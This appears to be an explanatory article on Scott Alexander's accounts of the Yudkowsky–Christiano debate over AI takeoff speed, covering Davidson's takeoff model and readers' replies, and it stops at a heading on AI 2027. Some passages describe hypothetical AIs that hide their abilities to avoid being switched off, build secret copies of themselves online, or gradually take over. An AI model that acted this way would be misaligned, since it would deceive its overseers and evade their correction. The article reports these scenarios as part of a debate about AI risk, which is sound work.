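# Scott Alexander on the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate about AI takeoff speed

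## The dispute that Alexander set out to explain

"Takeoff" is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect such a period disagree about how long it will last and how much the rest of the world will notice before it is over. On 4 April 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which explained one long dispute on the subject for general readers. Alexander returned to the question in 2023, co-wrote the takeoff scenario AI 2027 in 2025, and published detailed forecasts in 2026.

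Alexander, a psychiatrist by training, writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and came to the dispute as an interested reader. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, or AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He expects takeoff to be sudden and probably to kill everyone. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also thinks AI could be catastrophic, but expects the world to change a great deal before the most dangerous systems exist.

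### From Hanson to Christiano

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. MIRI later published the exchange as Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* (2013). Much of it concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Yudkowsky thought this loop, together with more computing power, would take AI from human-like to unimaginably capable in a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Such a jump was nicknamed "foom". Hanson expected a more gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, without a single day when industrialisation happened.

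Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, and Alexander thought this made Hanson's position less relevant by 2022. Christiano had restated the gradualist case without assuming brain uploads in "Takeoff Speeds", an essay published on 24 February 2018. Its basic argument is that anyone who can build a powerful machine could have built a slightly worse one somewhat earlier, and the slightly worse one would already have had almost as large an effect. Incredibly powerful AI should therefore arrive in a world that very powerful AI has already transformed.

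On 14 September 2021, at the request of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section on a chat server, typing objections. Christiano joined late that evening to argue. Their exchange is irritable in places, and the transcript is long and hard for an outsider to follow. MIRI dates a second session, with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, to 20–21 September. MIRI published these logs and others in instalments from November, and its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the last of them.

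Alexander was by then working through the material in a series of posts. The first, *Practically-a-book review* (2022), appeared on 18 January and covered Yudkowsky's argument with Ngo about whether AI can remain a tool without becoming an agent with aims of its own. The second, on 23 February, discussed Yudkowsky's attack on Bio Anchors, Cotra's 2020 forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. The third, on takeoff speeds, drew on several blog posts and chat logs, and Alexander told the story as though it had all happened at once.

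### What "slow" and "fast" mean

The words "slow" and "fast" are misleading if taken in their everyday sense. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Christiano's "slow" takeoff, which would be over in years, is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's.

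Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.) "Complete" means that the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise even a sudden takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year span in which output at least doubles, assuming the economy does not shrink.

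If output doubles every *T* years, its annual growth rate is 2^(1/*T*) − 1. That gives:

| Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

So even in the slow scenario, the whole world economy grows at nearly seven times its present rate for four years, and then faster still. In a fast takeoff, AI jumps to superintelligence with little visible economic change beforehand. Alexander learned while writing the post that Christiano, the leading gradualist, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Christiano gave a 10 to 20% chance to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines.

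Christiano also claimed in his essay that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, since weaker systems will already be changing the world before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. People who expect slow takeoff usually place the large effects further from the present, and these effects come "sooner" only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, whose date is also disputed.

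Past economic growth gives some indication of how unusual a fast takeoff would be. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked estimates of world output for cases in which the economy doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled despite never having doubled in as little as 4,000 years before, and a probable earlier one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. On these figures, nothing in the last five thousand years has failed Christiano's test, not even the Industrial Revolution. The ancient estimates are sparse, though, and the two exceptions show that an economy can accelerate that abruptly.

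Others doubted that output was the right thing to measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, later Alexander's co-author on AI 2027, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that forecasters give it too much weight. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a narrower difficulty: AI could develop steadily and still fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because it starts as a tiny part of the economy. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year while everything else grows by 3%. The first one-year doubling of total output begins a little after the second year, and output has risen by only about a quarter in the four years before that point. This counts as a fast takeoff even though AI's growth rate never changed. If AI instead triples each year, the takeoff counts as slow. The criterion therefore measures how quickly AI comes to dominate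 the economy, which is related to the smoothness of technical progress but distinct from it.

### Yudkowsky's four objections

Alexander divides Yudkowsky's objections to the doubling claim into two contingent and two fundamental ones. In the contingent ones, Yudkowsky grants that AI may improve smoothly but denies that global economic statistics will show it.

Regulation is the first reason. Yudkowsky has seriously said that AI may end the world before ordinary buyers can get a self-driving car. On Christiano's model, AI that can drive should arrive well before superintelligence, add to economic output and alert people that something large is happening. Yudkowsky is willing to suppose that the cars will work a few years before the world ends, but governments will take longer than that to allow them on the road, and an AI can destroy the world without government approval. Another example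 in the chat was vaccines, which already take about a day to design but years to get approved for sale, so an AI that cuts the design time to an hour changes very little. Yudkowsky mainly expected world economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

Christiano answered that better AI could help produce factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some jurisdictions might refuse to build them, but he thought it improbable that the whole world would. Yudkowsky and Christiano did not settle this disagreement, and it made their views harder to test. Christiano had hoped to use revenue as a general measure of how much AI matters. If Yudkowsky expects bureaucracy to stop even a very capable system from earning much, then low revenue is no evidence against a coming jump, and most of the easily specified differences between the two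 forecasts disappear.

Deception could also hide progress. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to destroy humanity and whose IQ doubles every six months. Its IQ is now 200, and it expects to need 800, a year away, to build the necessary weapon. If humans would switch it off on learning how close it was, its best plan is to spend that year pretending to be less able than it is. Its growth would then look disappointing until the disaster. Yudkowsky's version depends on a threshold in incentives. An AI that can conceal 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators will do nothing suspicious, because it would get caught, but one that is sure of complete concealment will act. The two systems might be hours apart in development and nearly identical in ability, and the operators would see nothing until the second one acted.

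Unlike these arguments, the fundamental objections challenge Christiano's picture of the technology itself. The first is that equal steps on a smooth measure can have very unequal effects. Alexander illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, reaching 72.9 after six years and 218.7 after seven. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but the seventh year alone adds about 146 points. Alexander also supposes that people can measure this IQ only vaguely and indirectly. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark, while in the year it rises from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Historians could later identify the right measure and find that the rate of progress had been constant.

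The toy case shows that "smooth" and "sudden" can describe the same events. It also shows how the doubling criterion could fail, since an economy that gains little from an AI with an IQ of 73 has only a year left to react. It doesn't show whether real AI lies on such a curve, and for that Yudkowsky relies on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. By Alexander's account, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) as GPT-2. Perhaps most such increases will bring modest improvements, and one will bring an AI that can take over. Yudkowsky grants that a precursor will always exist, but it may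 give no useful warning. For example, there was a reactor that could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before the first nuclear reactor did so in Chicago.

Christiano thought the chimpanzee comparison was the best argument on the other side. He replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential, whereas AI developers will select for usefulness all along and should leave few such gains to be found. This persuaded Alexander not to put much weight on the comparison.

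Yudkowsky's other fundamental objection is that decisive inventions come from new ideas, not from enlarging old designs. The Wright brothers did not succeed by taking the last failed aeroplane and giving it four times the wingspan, and the Hiroshima bomb was not a scaled-up version of an earlier bomb. In his view, the first AI to transform the world would likewise come from someone discovering how to make machines truly intelligent, not from giving GPT-3 more parameters. In the chat, Yudkowsky used this against the second step of Christiano's basic argument. An earlier system may contain 95% of the technology and still have less than 10% of the impact. For example, no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

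Christiano replied that big jumps happen in neglected fields, where nobody has yet made the easy improvements. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, looked like a leap because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had set the standard. Christiano expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it was close to transforming the world, which would leave few openings for a single prototype to pull far ahead. If some system could "foom" in a day, he argued, one that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier and gone first. Yudkowsky doubted that investment would reach this scale, again because regulation would hold down the profits that attract it. This was one of the few disputed points on which evidence could arrive before takeoff.

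### Why the speed matters for policy

Alexander's 2022 post describes what the two views imply in practice. In a slow takeoff, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation turns catastrophic. Researchers can test AIs that are slightly below human level, governments have time to get involved, and nobody has to get every detail right in advance. But no single actor has much control, apart from a few large players such as the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the biggest companies, and the outcome depends on ordinary political and economic competition.

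In a fast takeoff, the conventional view will still be that transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives. Researchers must finish the theory of how to align it beforehand, without trial and error, and have it ready to load into the first such system. Whoever builds that system completely controls what follows and could, if wise enough, do everything right without lobbying any government. Alexander concluded that the slower a takeoff people expect, the less effort they should put into settling every technical detail in advance and the more into being able to steer government and corporate policy.

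This reasoning assumes that people who receive a warning will use it. Christiano's essay had predicted that by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged, "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky commented in September 2021 that the world was, in a sense, already freaking out about Covid, while the American drug regulator kept to its leisurely pace and rich countries saw no need to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.

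## Alexander's judgement in April 2022 and the replies to it

Alexander sided with Christiano on most of the individual arguments, then closed the post with a verdict taken from two polls.

### Chimpanzees and other analogies

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander works out what the chimpanzee comparison would mean if AI developed at the same relative speed as evolution. He dates AI research from 1955, so the 67 years to 2022 would correspond to the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. On that scale, the roughly seven million years of evolution between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year of AI research. A chimpanzee-level AI probably could not double world output, so human-level AI would follow within a year of a system with little economic value, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion. Alexander calls the assumption of equal relative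 speeds very unlikely and forced.

Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for technology. Alexander illustrates this with a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Only a company strangely indifferent to profit could leave such a gain untouched for years. AI companies do care about profit, so if a trivial change would make their product ten times better, they will make it.

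Yudkowsky granted that aiming for general ability should change the curve of progress somewhat, but he drew another lesson from human evolution, which Alexander's post does not discuss. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he argued that a small change to something like a chimpanzee brain must have opened up many new fields at once, and that such changes are possible whatever evolution was selecting for (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano's essay had argued that developers would sacrifice speed and cost to get general ability as early as possible, so it would first appear in a weak form. Yudkowsky found this very plausible, but saw no reason why a project that then received a hundred times more computing power should need five years to reach a dangerous level.

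Alexander concluded that the comparison deserves little weight. Yudkowsky had said that he preferred the method of his 2013 essay "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which was to try to reason about how AI would work instead of relying on analogies. Alexander was willing to accept that, but thought Yudkowsky should then stop bringing up chimpanzees. Alexander seems right to discount the comparison as evidence about takeoff speed. Human evolution is evidence that a small change in design can bring a very large gain in ability, but it doesn't show how likely AI developers are to discover such a change late, when they already have enormous computing power to apply to it.

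The other historical comparisons were no more conclusive. Alexander called them "reference class tennis", an old phrase for trading analogies back and forth, and parodied the game by arguing that AI will be slow because it has a hard case like a turtle, or fast because it is dangerous like a tiger. Yudkowsky favoured comparisons with nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin, AlphaGo and AlphaFold (DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins). Christiano favoured the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, computers, ships and chess programs. Alexander thought both were trying hard to avoid the game but neither entirely succeeded. Even comparisons with board games support opposite views, since chess programs improved gradually and AlphaGo was suddenly much better than earlier Go programs.

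### Does self-improvement have a threshold?

Alexander thought that Yudkowsky most wanted to discuss recursive self-improvement. In the 2013 essay, Yudkowsky imagined minds that run a million times faster than human ones, and asked whether they would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips. They would need about 47 seconds if thinking time were the only constraint, though Alexander added that other constraints would limit progress at such speeds. The example still shows why past growth rates may be a poor guide, because they reflect how much intelligence people could apply to the problem, and AI would change that.

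Christiano agreed that AI able to develop better AI would lead to runaway growth. He denied that this implied a sudden jump, because AI that is moderately good at improving itself should come before AI that is very good at it.

Yudkowsky replied with a comparison from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, the multiplication factor is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron releases. With a factor of 0.999, a population of neutrons shrinks to about 37% of its original size after a thousand generations and to almost nothing after ten thousand. With a factor of 1.001, it grows 2.7-fold after a thousand generations and about 22,000-fold after ten thousand. A small difference in the factor can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. By analogy, an AI slightly worse at improving itself might achieve very little.

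Alexander found the nuclear analogy confusing. He reasoned that neutrons get lost but an AI does not forget its improvements, so any AI that can consistently make itself smarter is already "critical" in some sense. He instead imagined that Elon Musk becomes immortal, replaces his brain with an equally capable computer that he can edit, and retires to study AI and tinker with it. In this scenario, Musk's first breakthrough takes a year and raises his IQ by one point. The second could take longer, because he has already made the easiest improvement, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. An intelligence explosion requires the gains in intelligence to outweigh the increasing difficulty of further improvements. Alexander noted some research finding that science usually needs exponentially more researchers to keep making discoveries at a constant rate. This suggests that ideas get harder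 to find, but he thought other factors were outweighing that in AI.

The Musk example, when put into numbers, contains the threshold that Alexander could not find in the neutron comparison. Suppose the first breakthrough takes one year. If each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of them fit into ten years. If each takes 10% more time, the first ten need about 16 years, and the pace keeps slowing. An observer could easily miss the difference at first, since the first three breakthroughs take 2.7 years in the faster case and 3.3 in the slower one.

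However, a threshold does not by itself make growth sudden. With a multiplication factor of 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. A reactor gets through these quickly, but if a generation of AI improvements took a month, doubling would take 58 years. Christiano later wrote on the forum LessWrong that even very weak systems can have a factor above one, and that what matters is how long they take to make each improvement. He thought AI would pass this threshold well before takeoff, while its progress was still slow.

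Yudkowsky argued that humans went from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolution. He suggested that the equivalent for AI might be a month, or even an hour. This argument relies on the same conversion between evolutionary and technological time that Alexander had called forced.

Alexander thought other assumptions explained Yudkowsky's confidence better than criticality did. One is that an AI as intelligent as Musk need not spend years on its first breakthrough, because its developers can soon make it much smarter with more hardware and better algorithms. Another is that small differences in intelligence may matter enormously in research. Alexander suggested that if only people of average intelligence had ever done mathematics, the mathematician Terence Tao could advance the subject by centuries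 in a very short time.

### Codex and the hidden cliff

Alexander counters this with an argument that Christiano might make about Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code. Even a very stupid AI contributes to AI research if it helps a researcher program faster. As the tools improve, each breakthrough will need fewer hours of human work. That number will fall to 0.001 before it reaches zero, and the final drop will not make a huge difference.

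Alexander considered two ways Yudkowsky could resist. Yudkowsky could deny that any AI short of full generality can do two-thirds of groundbreaking research. Alexander doubted this, since there are probably laboratories where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems. Yudkowsky could instead expect AI to pass through the intermediate levels in hours or days. Alexander replied that Codex had probably made research a little easier, and superintelligence had not followed within days. He concluded that Yudkowsky had to assume a tool that helps slightly, then a long stretch in which better technology yields nothing, then superintelligence. Alexander saw no evidence for such a specific sequence. He argued that someone who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau needs good reasons to believe in a huge cliff just out of sight, even if there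 have been three smaller cliffs along the way.

Yudkowsky had objected to this kind of reasoning in advance. He accused Christiano of treating smooth change as the default, finding reasons to set aside each counterexample, and then returning to the default as though it were established. He also objected that Christiano's argument needed mediocre self-improvement to come five years before great self-improvement, but Christiano had shown only that it comes first. Yudkowsky argued that feedback loops do not turn gradual changes in design into gradual changes in output.

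Yudkowsky also said that human experience is a poor guide here, because people cannot read their own source code or make copies of themselves to experiment on. In *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, he sketches how a jump might happen. A company uses an AI internally to help build smaller ones. It then applies the next version to itself, gets a substantially better system, and gives that system ten times more computing power. The result is general enough to realise that it should hide its abilities, and it builds a secret copy elsewhere on the internet. He stressed that this was only one way a system could have a far greater effect than its close precursor. He was happy to say that the clock had already started with early systems such as GPT-3, "for all the good it does".

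Smooth progress so far is evidence against a later threshold only if people who believe in the threshold expected something else by now, and Yudkowsky mostly did not. In comments on the log, he described his story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. If the events of the years before 2022 were equally likely under both views, they don't change the odds between them. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if they agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky should not claim afterwards that the world had looked as he said, a rule that also applies to Christiano and to Alexander's plateau.

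Alexander's remaining point is that cliffs are rare. If there were three in a thousand miles, the chance of one in any given mile would be about 0.3%. But Yudkowsky expects the cliff around the point where AI no longer needs people to improve it, rather than at a random mile, and Christiano also expects AI to reach that point.

The arithmetic of automation gives some reason to expect a steeper slope near that point. If AI does part of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the human part limits the overall speed. Automating two-thirds of the work makes research three times as fast, automating 90% ten times, and automating 99.9% a thousand times, so most of the acceleration comes late. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and one view in the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* is that the law could decide whether takeoff is slow.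 Alexander may well be right that the last thousandth of the human work matters little, but how abrupt the process looks depends on how long AI takes to get from 90% to 99.9%, and Codex was almost no evidence about that. Alexander's demand for specific evidence is a fair answer to anyone who is confident of a cliff, but it does not justify confidence that the plateau continues.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing most of it. By that definition, Codex was part of the loop in 2022, so asking whether the loop has "already begun" doesn't help much in judging how fast it would later run.

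### Smooth trends and surprising abilities

Alexander also reports an exchange among readers of the original debate that began with a disagreement about GPT-3. Yudkowsky thought the GPT models had appeared surprisingly suddenly. The forecaster Matthew Barnett pointed to their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts what comes next, on a standard collection of text called the Penn Treebank. The models mostly continued the existing trend, though Barnett thought GPT-3 was ahead of it by perhaps one or two years of ordinary progress.

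The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the trend's continuation was itself significant. A technology typically improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as its possibilities run out, so a long steady trend needs new technologies to take over as older ones slow down. GPT-3 had shown that making language models bigger still improved them, which many people had doubted. Alexander thought this was a good point but irrelevant to the question, since progress that depends on particular inventions can still be gradual and predictable.

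Gwern's other, more serious objection was that GPT-3 could do things no one had predicted from its perplexity, and that nothing about a particular score marks it as the point where models stop being toys and become useful. Alexander imagines an AI that is useless at a perplexity of 80 and, a year later, can take over the world at 79. Yudkowsky agreed, and called the gradualist argument a shell game because gradualists point to a smooth line that has no known relation to the important abilities, then tell everyone to expect those abilities to arrive smoothly too. No one knows where on the line the jumps occur, though someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets might.

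Christiano said this seemed "totally bogus". He was willing to predict the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its performance on any existing benchmark, and said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought these were wrong. Alexander read this as partly an argument from incredulity, which assumed that AI must have some meaningful effects that people can trace gradually. Christiano already knew why Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep such effects out of the economic figures.

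Barnett had some evidence that the smooth line was somewhat connected to useful ability. In Google's research on a chatbot, the model's perplexity was nearly linearly related to human ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were. Barnett allowed that some skills, possibly including arithmetic, might behave differently, but expected these to be harder to find. Gwern thought performance on most practical tasks was very jumpy. Another reader explained that a graph of the playing strength of Go programs can predict when they will suddenly start beating professionals, because the professionals' strength can be drawn on the same graph. No one could draw such a line for the ability to seize power. Without that line, Christiano's forecast of ample warning is weaker, but Yudkowsky is equally unable to say that the dangerous level will arrive suddenly.

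### "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally"

When Yudkowsky and Christiano talked, they spent most of the time trying to work out where they disagreed. They struggled to find testable predictions for the next five years, although they later settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander found the conversation disappointing. His verdict, under the heading "And The Winner Is…", was "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally".

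In his verdict, Alexander reported what other people thought. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's doubling claim a 69% chance of coming true. That favoured Christiano, but the figure had fallen by about 4% after the debate, which suggested that Yudkowsky had won some people over. Rafael Harth, a LessWrong user, had also surveyed readers on a scale from 1 (strongly for Christiano) to 9 (strongly for Yudkowsky), and their median answer moved from 5 to 7.

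Alexander calls the two results similar, but they agree only on the direction of movement. Harth's readers started at the midpoint and ended on Yudkowsky's side of it, so only the Metaculus result supports "Paul absolutely". The movement may also reflect who argued more. In a discussion of the survey, one reader noted that Yudkowsky had made many arguments and Christiano almost none, because by the time Christiano joined the chat they were looking for a bet. Another observed that people tend to move towards whatever case they have just read, without allowing for arguments they haven't yet heard.

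One problem with the Metaculus figure is that *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) is not due to resolve until 2050, and if Yudkowsky's version of a fast takeoff occurs, no forecaster will be alive to receive points for predicting it. Another is that the question measures economic output, which can jump even when the technology develops steadily. Daniel Kokotajlo gave fast takeoff a 70% chance by an intuitive definition, but about 85% by the doubling criterion. By April 2025 the Metaculus forecast had fallen to 57%, with 221 forecasters. Metaculus also has a question on the other half of Christiano's claim, that output will double over eight years before it doubles in two. That question, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete* (2022), opened three days after Alexander's post and stood at 61% with 45 forecasters. These numbers show that people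 interested in the subject remained divided, and roughly how far a debate shifted them, but they are weak evidence about how AI will develop.

Near the end of his post, Alexander presented the view of Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong organiser who writes as Raemon, that Christiano's world might be the more frightening one. In that world, Arnold thought, surprising technologies could upset any plan for making AI safe before anyone carried it out, and fairly simple systems could kill everyone before self-improving ones existed. Alexander himself advised preparing for both kinds of takeoff, and arguing about which was more likely only where preparing for one took away from preparing for the other.

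### Replies to Alexander's post

Many readers used Alexander's account as an introduction to the debate. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a post on the EA Forum, calls it "incredibly clear and informative", and its author wanted to produce something similar for the other conversations. Commenters on Alexander's post were more critical, especially of the self-improvement argument.

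Several people objected that the thought experiment about Musk assumes its conclusion. One asked why Musk should find any breakthrough before the heat death of the universe, and wondered whether intelligence has a ceiling, since evolution has never produced anyone with an IQ of 500. Others answered that brains need a lot of energy and that a body has to carry them around. Computers face neither limit in the same form, so the point where evolution stopped is little evidence of where computers would.

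One commenter wrote that making a new computer chip can take a month, so even a designer who responds instantly to the results has to wait for the next batch. Another said that the economics of chip factories and customer demand limited progress more than a lack of intelligence did. These replies count against a takeoff within hours if it depends on new hardware. They count less against a takeoff in which an AI finds better algorithms for the chips it already has, although testing them would also take time.

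Another reader pointed out that Google was already using AI to help design the chips on which it would train later AI, with people still involved. This looked like the mediocre self-improvement that Christiano had predicted. A commenter who had experimented with GPT-2's poetry gave an example for Yudkowsky's side. GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic partly because of the way it divided numbers into chunks before processing them. No one had chosen that method with arithmetic in mind, and a larger model could overcome the handicap without its makers knowing about it. Once they knew, a simple fix might make much smaller models better too. If so, competitive AI companies can accidentally overlook large gains, which Alexander's story of the missing sales department had made seem unlikely.

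Several readers also returned to AlphaGo, arguing that its development may have been incremental inside DeepMind but that the public saw a sudden leap. A company could experience a slow takeoff while everyone outside experienced a fast one, and a criterion based on world output cannot distinguish the two.

Some readers rejected the framing of the debate. One compared the debaters to a doctor who tries to diagnose cancer from a blurry photograph of a lump instead of ordering tests. Others replied that no suitable test was available, and that physicists had been right to warn the American president about atomic bombs before anyone had built one. Another commenter did not expect world output ever to double in four years, let alone in one. This commenter considered Christiano's position extreme and Yudkowsky's even more so, and thought the comparison made Christiano look moderate.

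## From "slow takeoff" to AI 2027, 2023 to spring 2025

In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2023, Alexander called his earlier use of "slow takeoff" a mistake. As penance, he explained at length a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. Davidson thought the term was a misnomer because AI progress could be gradual, continuous and very fast at the same time. Alexander compared this to the face of Mount Everest. No point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it.

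Alexander added that a "slow" takeoff in some sense has to be faster than a "fast" one. If a sudden leap lies ahead, researchers will reach it sooner with AIs already speeding up their work than they would alone. Christiano had made a similar claim in 2018, that slow takeoff means larger effects sooner, and Yudkowsky had called it disingenuous. Alexander's version avoids part of that complaint because it compares two futures with the leap at the same point in AI research, but it doesn't help decide whether there is a leap.

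### Davidson's model

Bio Anchors had estimated when developers would have enough computation to train a human-level AI. Davidson added the effect of AI on AI research. His model ranks every AI by its effective compute, which is its training computation adjusted for the efficiency of current algorithms. The model assumes that more effective compute means more ability. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do 100%. An AI only needs the intelligence for a job to count as able to do it, so it might count as able to do plumbing before anyone has connected it to a robot body.

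Davidson then had to guess how much more effective compute an AI needs to do all jobs than to do 20% of them. A person of low intelligence could perhaps do 20% of jobs, and human brains differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, which suggests a small gap. But AI already wrote better essays than some people, so the comparison with humans may be misleading. GPT-4 took about a hundred times as much effective compute as GPT-3, and the step from 20% of jobs to all of them looks larger than the step between those two models. Davidson used considerations like these, which Alexander called hand-wavy, to settle on a range from ten to a billion times as much, with most weight around 10,000.

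Two feedback loops shorten the time to cross this gap. In the first, impressive demonstrations attract investors, who pay for larger training runs. Davidson represented this as a single "wakeup time" in about 2034, which Alexander already thought was far too late. In the second, AI does a growing share of the research, beginning with tools like Codex.

Alexander quotes Davidson's calculation of how strong the second loop could become. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Further doublings get harder, so by the time AGI arrives (here, AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional), a doubling might take a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years.

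But training an AI takes far more computation than running it. A company that trained AGI with 10^32 operations over four months would have chips that perform about 10^25 operations a second. A tenth of those chips could run 100 million AGIs at 10^16 operations a second each. If each does as much in a day as a human researcher, the first doubling takes

4,000,000 researcher-years ÷ 100,000,000 researchers = 0.04 years,

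or about two weeks. Davidson rounds this up to about a month. Both figures assume that 100 million researchers can divide the work among themselves and never have to wait for anything.

Davidson's full model has a parameter for each of these problems. One reduces the benefit of parallel work, since adding workers does not always speed up a task. The other, written ρ (rho), comes from a standard economic formula for how well machines can replace labour. At ρ = 1 they replace it perfectly, and the further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcest input limits output. Alexander first says that ρ near zero means no bottlenecks, but later says it means that bottlenecks dominate. In the standard formula, zero lies between those extremes. Davidson used −0.5, which he took from the most similar economic cases.

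If people still do a share *s* of the work at their old pace, the formula limits the overall speed-up to *s*^(1/ρ), however fast AI does the rest. Amdahl's law, which came up in the 2022 argument about automating research, is the case where ρ = −1, so the limit is 1/*s*. Davidson's ρ of −0.5 raises the limit to 1/*s*².

| Share of work left to people | Greatest speed-up, ρ = −1 | Greatest speed-up, ρ = −0.5 |
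|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 times | 4 times |
| One tenth | 10 times | 100 times |
| One hundredth | 100 times | 10,000 times |

These limits rise only while the share of work left to people keeps shrinking. If a tenth of the work always consists of waiting for experiments or new chips, the limit stays at 100 no matter how many AIs there are.

### Three years, then a few months

Davidson ran many simulations with different values for the sixteen main parameters and about fifty others. In the typical result, AI goes from 20% of jobs to 100% in about three years, and reaches human level in 2043. Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow 1 to 12 months later. Software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year, and AGI would make software research more than ten times as productive.

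Alexander trusted Davidson's estimate of takeoff length more than his date for AGI. Forecasters can adjust their parameters until the answer matches what people around them already think, and 2043 was very close to that view. No such consensus existed on takeoff speed, and three years sounded crazy enough that Davidson had probably not steered towards it. That is weak evidence, but Alexander also experimented with an online version of the model. Most changes moved the date of AGI but did not remove the explosion. He could remove it by making parallel work nearly useless or bottlenecks nearly total, but neither seemed to fit real economies. The tool's "conservative" preset also removed it, even after he had set those two parameters back to normal, and he couldn't tell which other assumptions were responsible.

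Davidson measures what AI could do, so a three-year takeoff in his sense may be slow or fast by Christiano's criterion, depending on how quickly businesses put AI to work.

The model also leaves out the takeoff Yudkowsky had in mind, in which someone discovers a new kind of AI that works far better than deep learning. Davidson tried to strengthen the chimpanzee argument against Christiano's reply that evolution had not been selecting for technology. He imagined that evolution had been selecting for speed and had produced cheetahs and falcons, then by accident produced humans, who were slow but built cars and rockets. In that world, a new design would have beaten a long line of optimised ones at their own task. Davidson thought this made a sudden jump in AI somewhat more likely, but gave it little weight because it was one imaginary example. He treated it as possible evidence for a very small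 gap in effective compute. Alexander objected that a new paradigm might need less computation than existing systems, and that a sufficiently clever person might find it today. He conceded that Davidson was "not really modeling this", and that people who expect a new paradigm won't like the model.

*Tales Of Takeover In CCF-World*, which followed on Astral Codex Ten in July 2023, imagines a continuous but fast takeoff. No single AI gets far enough ahead to seize control. Perhaps three to ten companies build rival systems, people hand over more and more of the economy, and humans end up as a weak faction among stronger ones, like Native Americans among the European powers. People get more warnings than in Yudkowsky's version and can recover from their first few mistakes. They could offer a reward to misaligned AIs that turn themselves in, which would be useless against an AI that could take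 over on its own. But Alexander expected this to happen within three or four years, so people would still need a strategy in advance.

### Alexander's part in AI 2027

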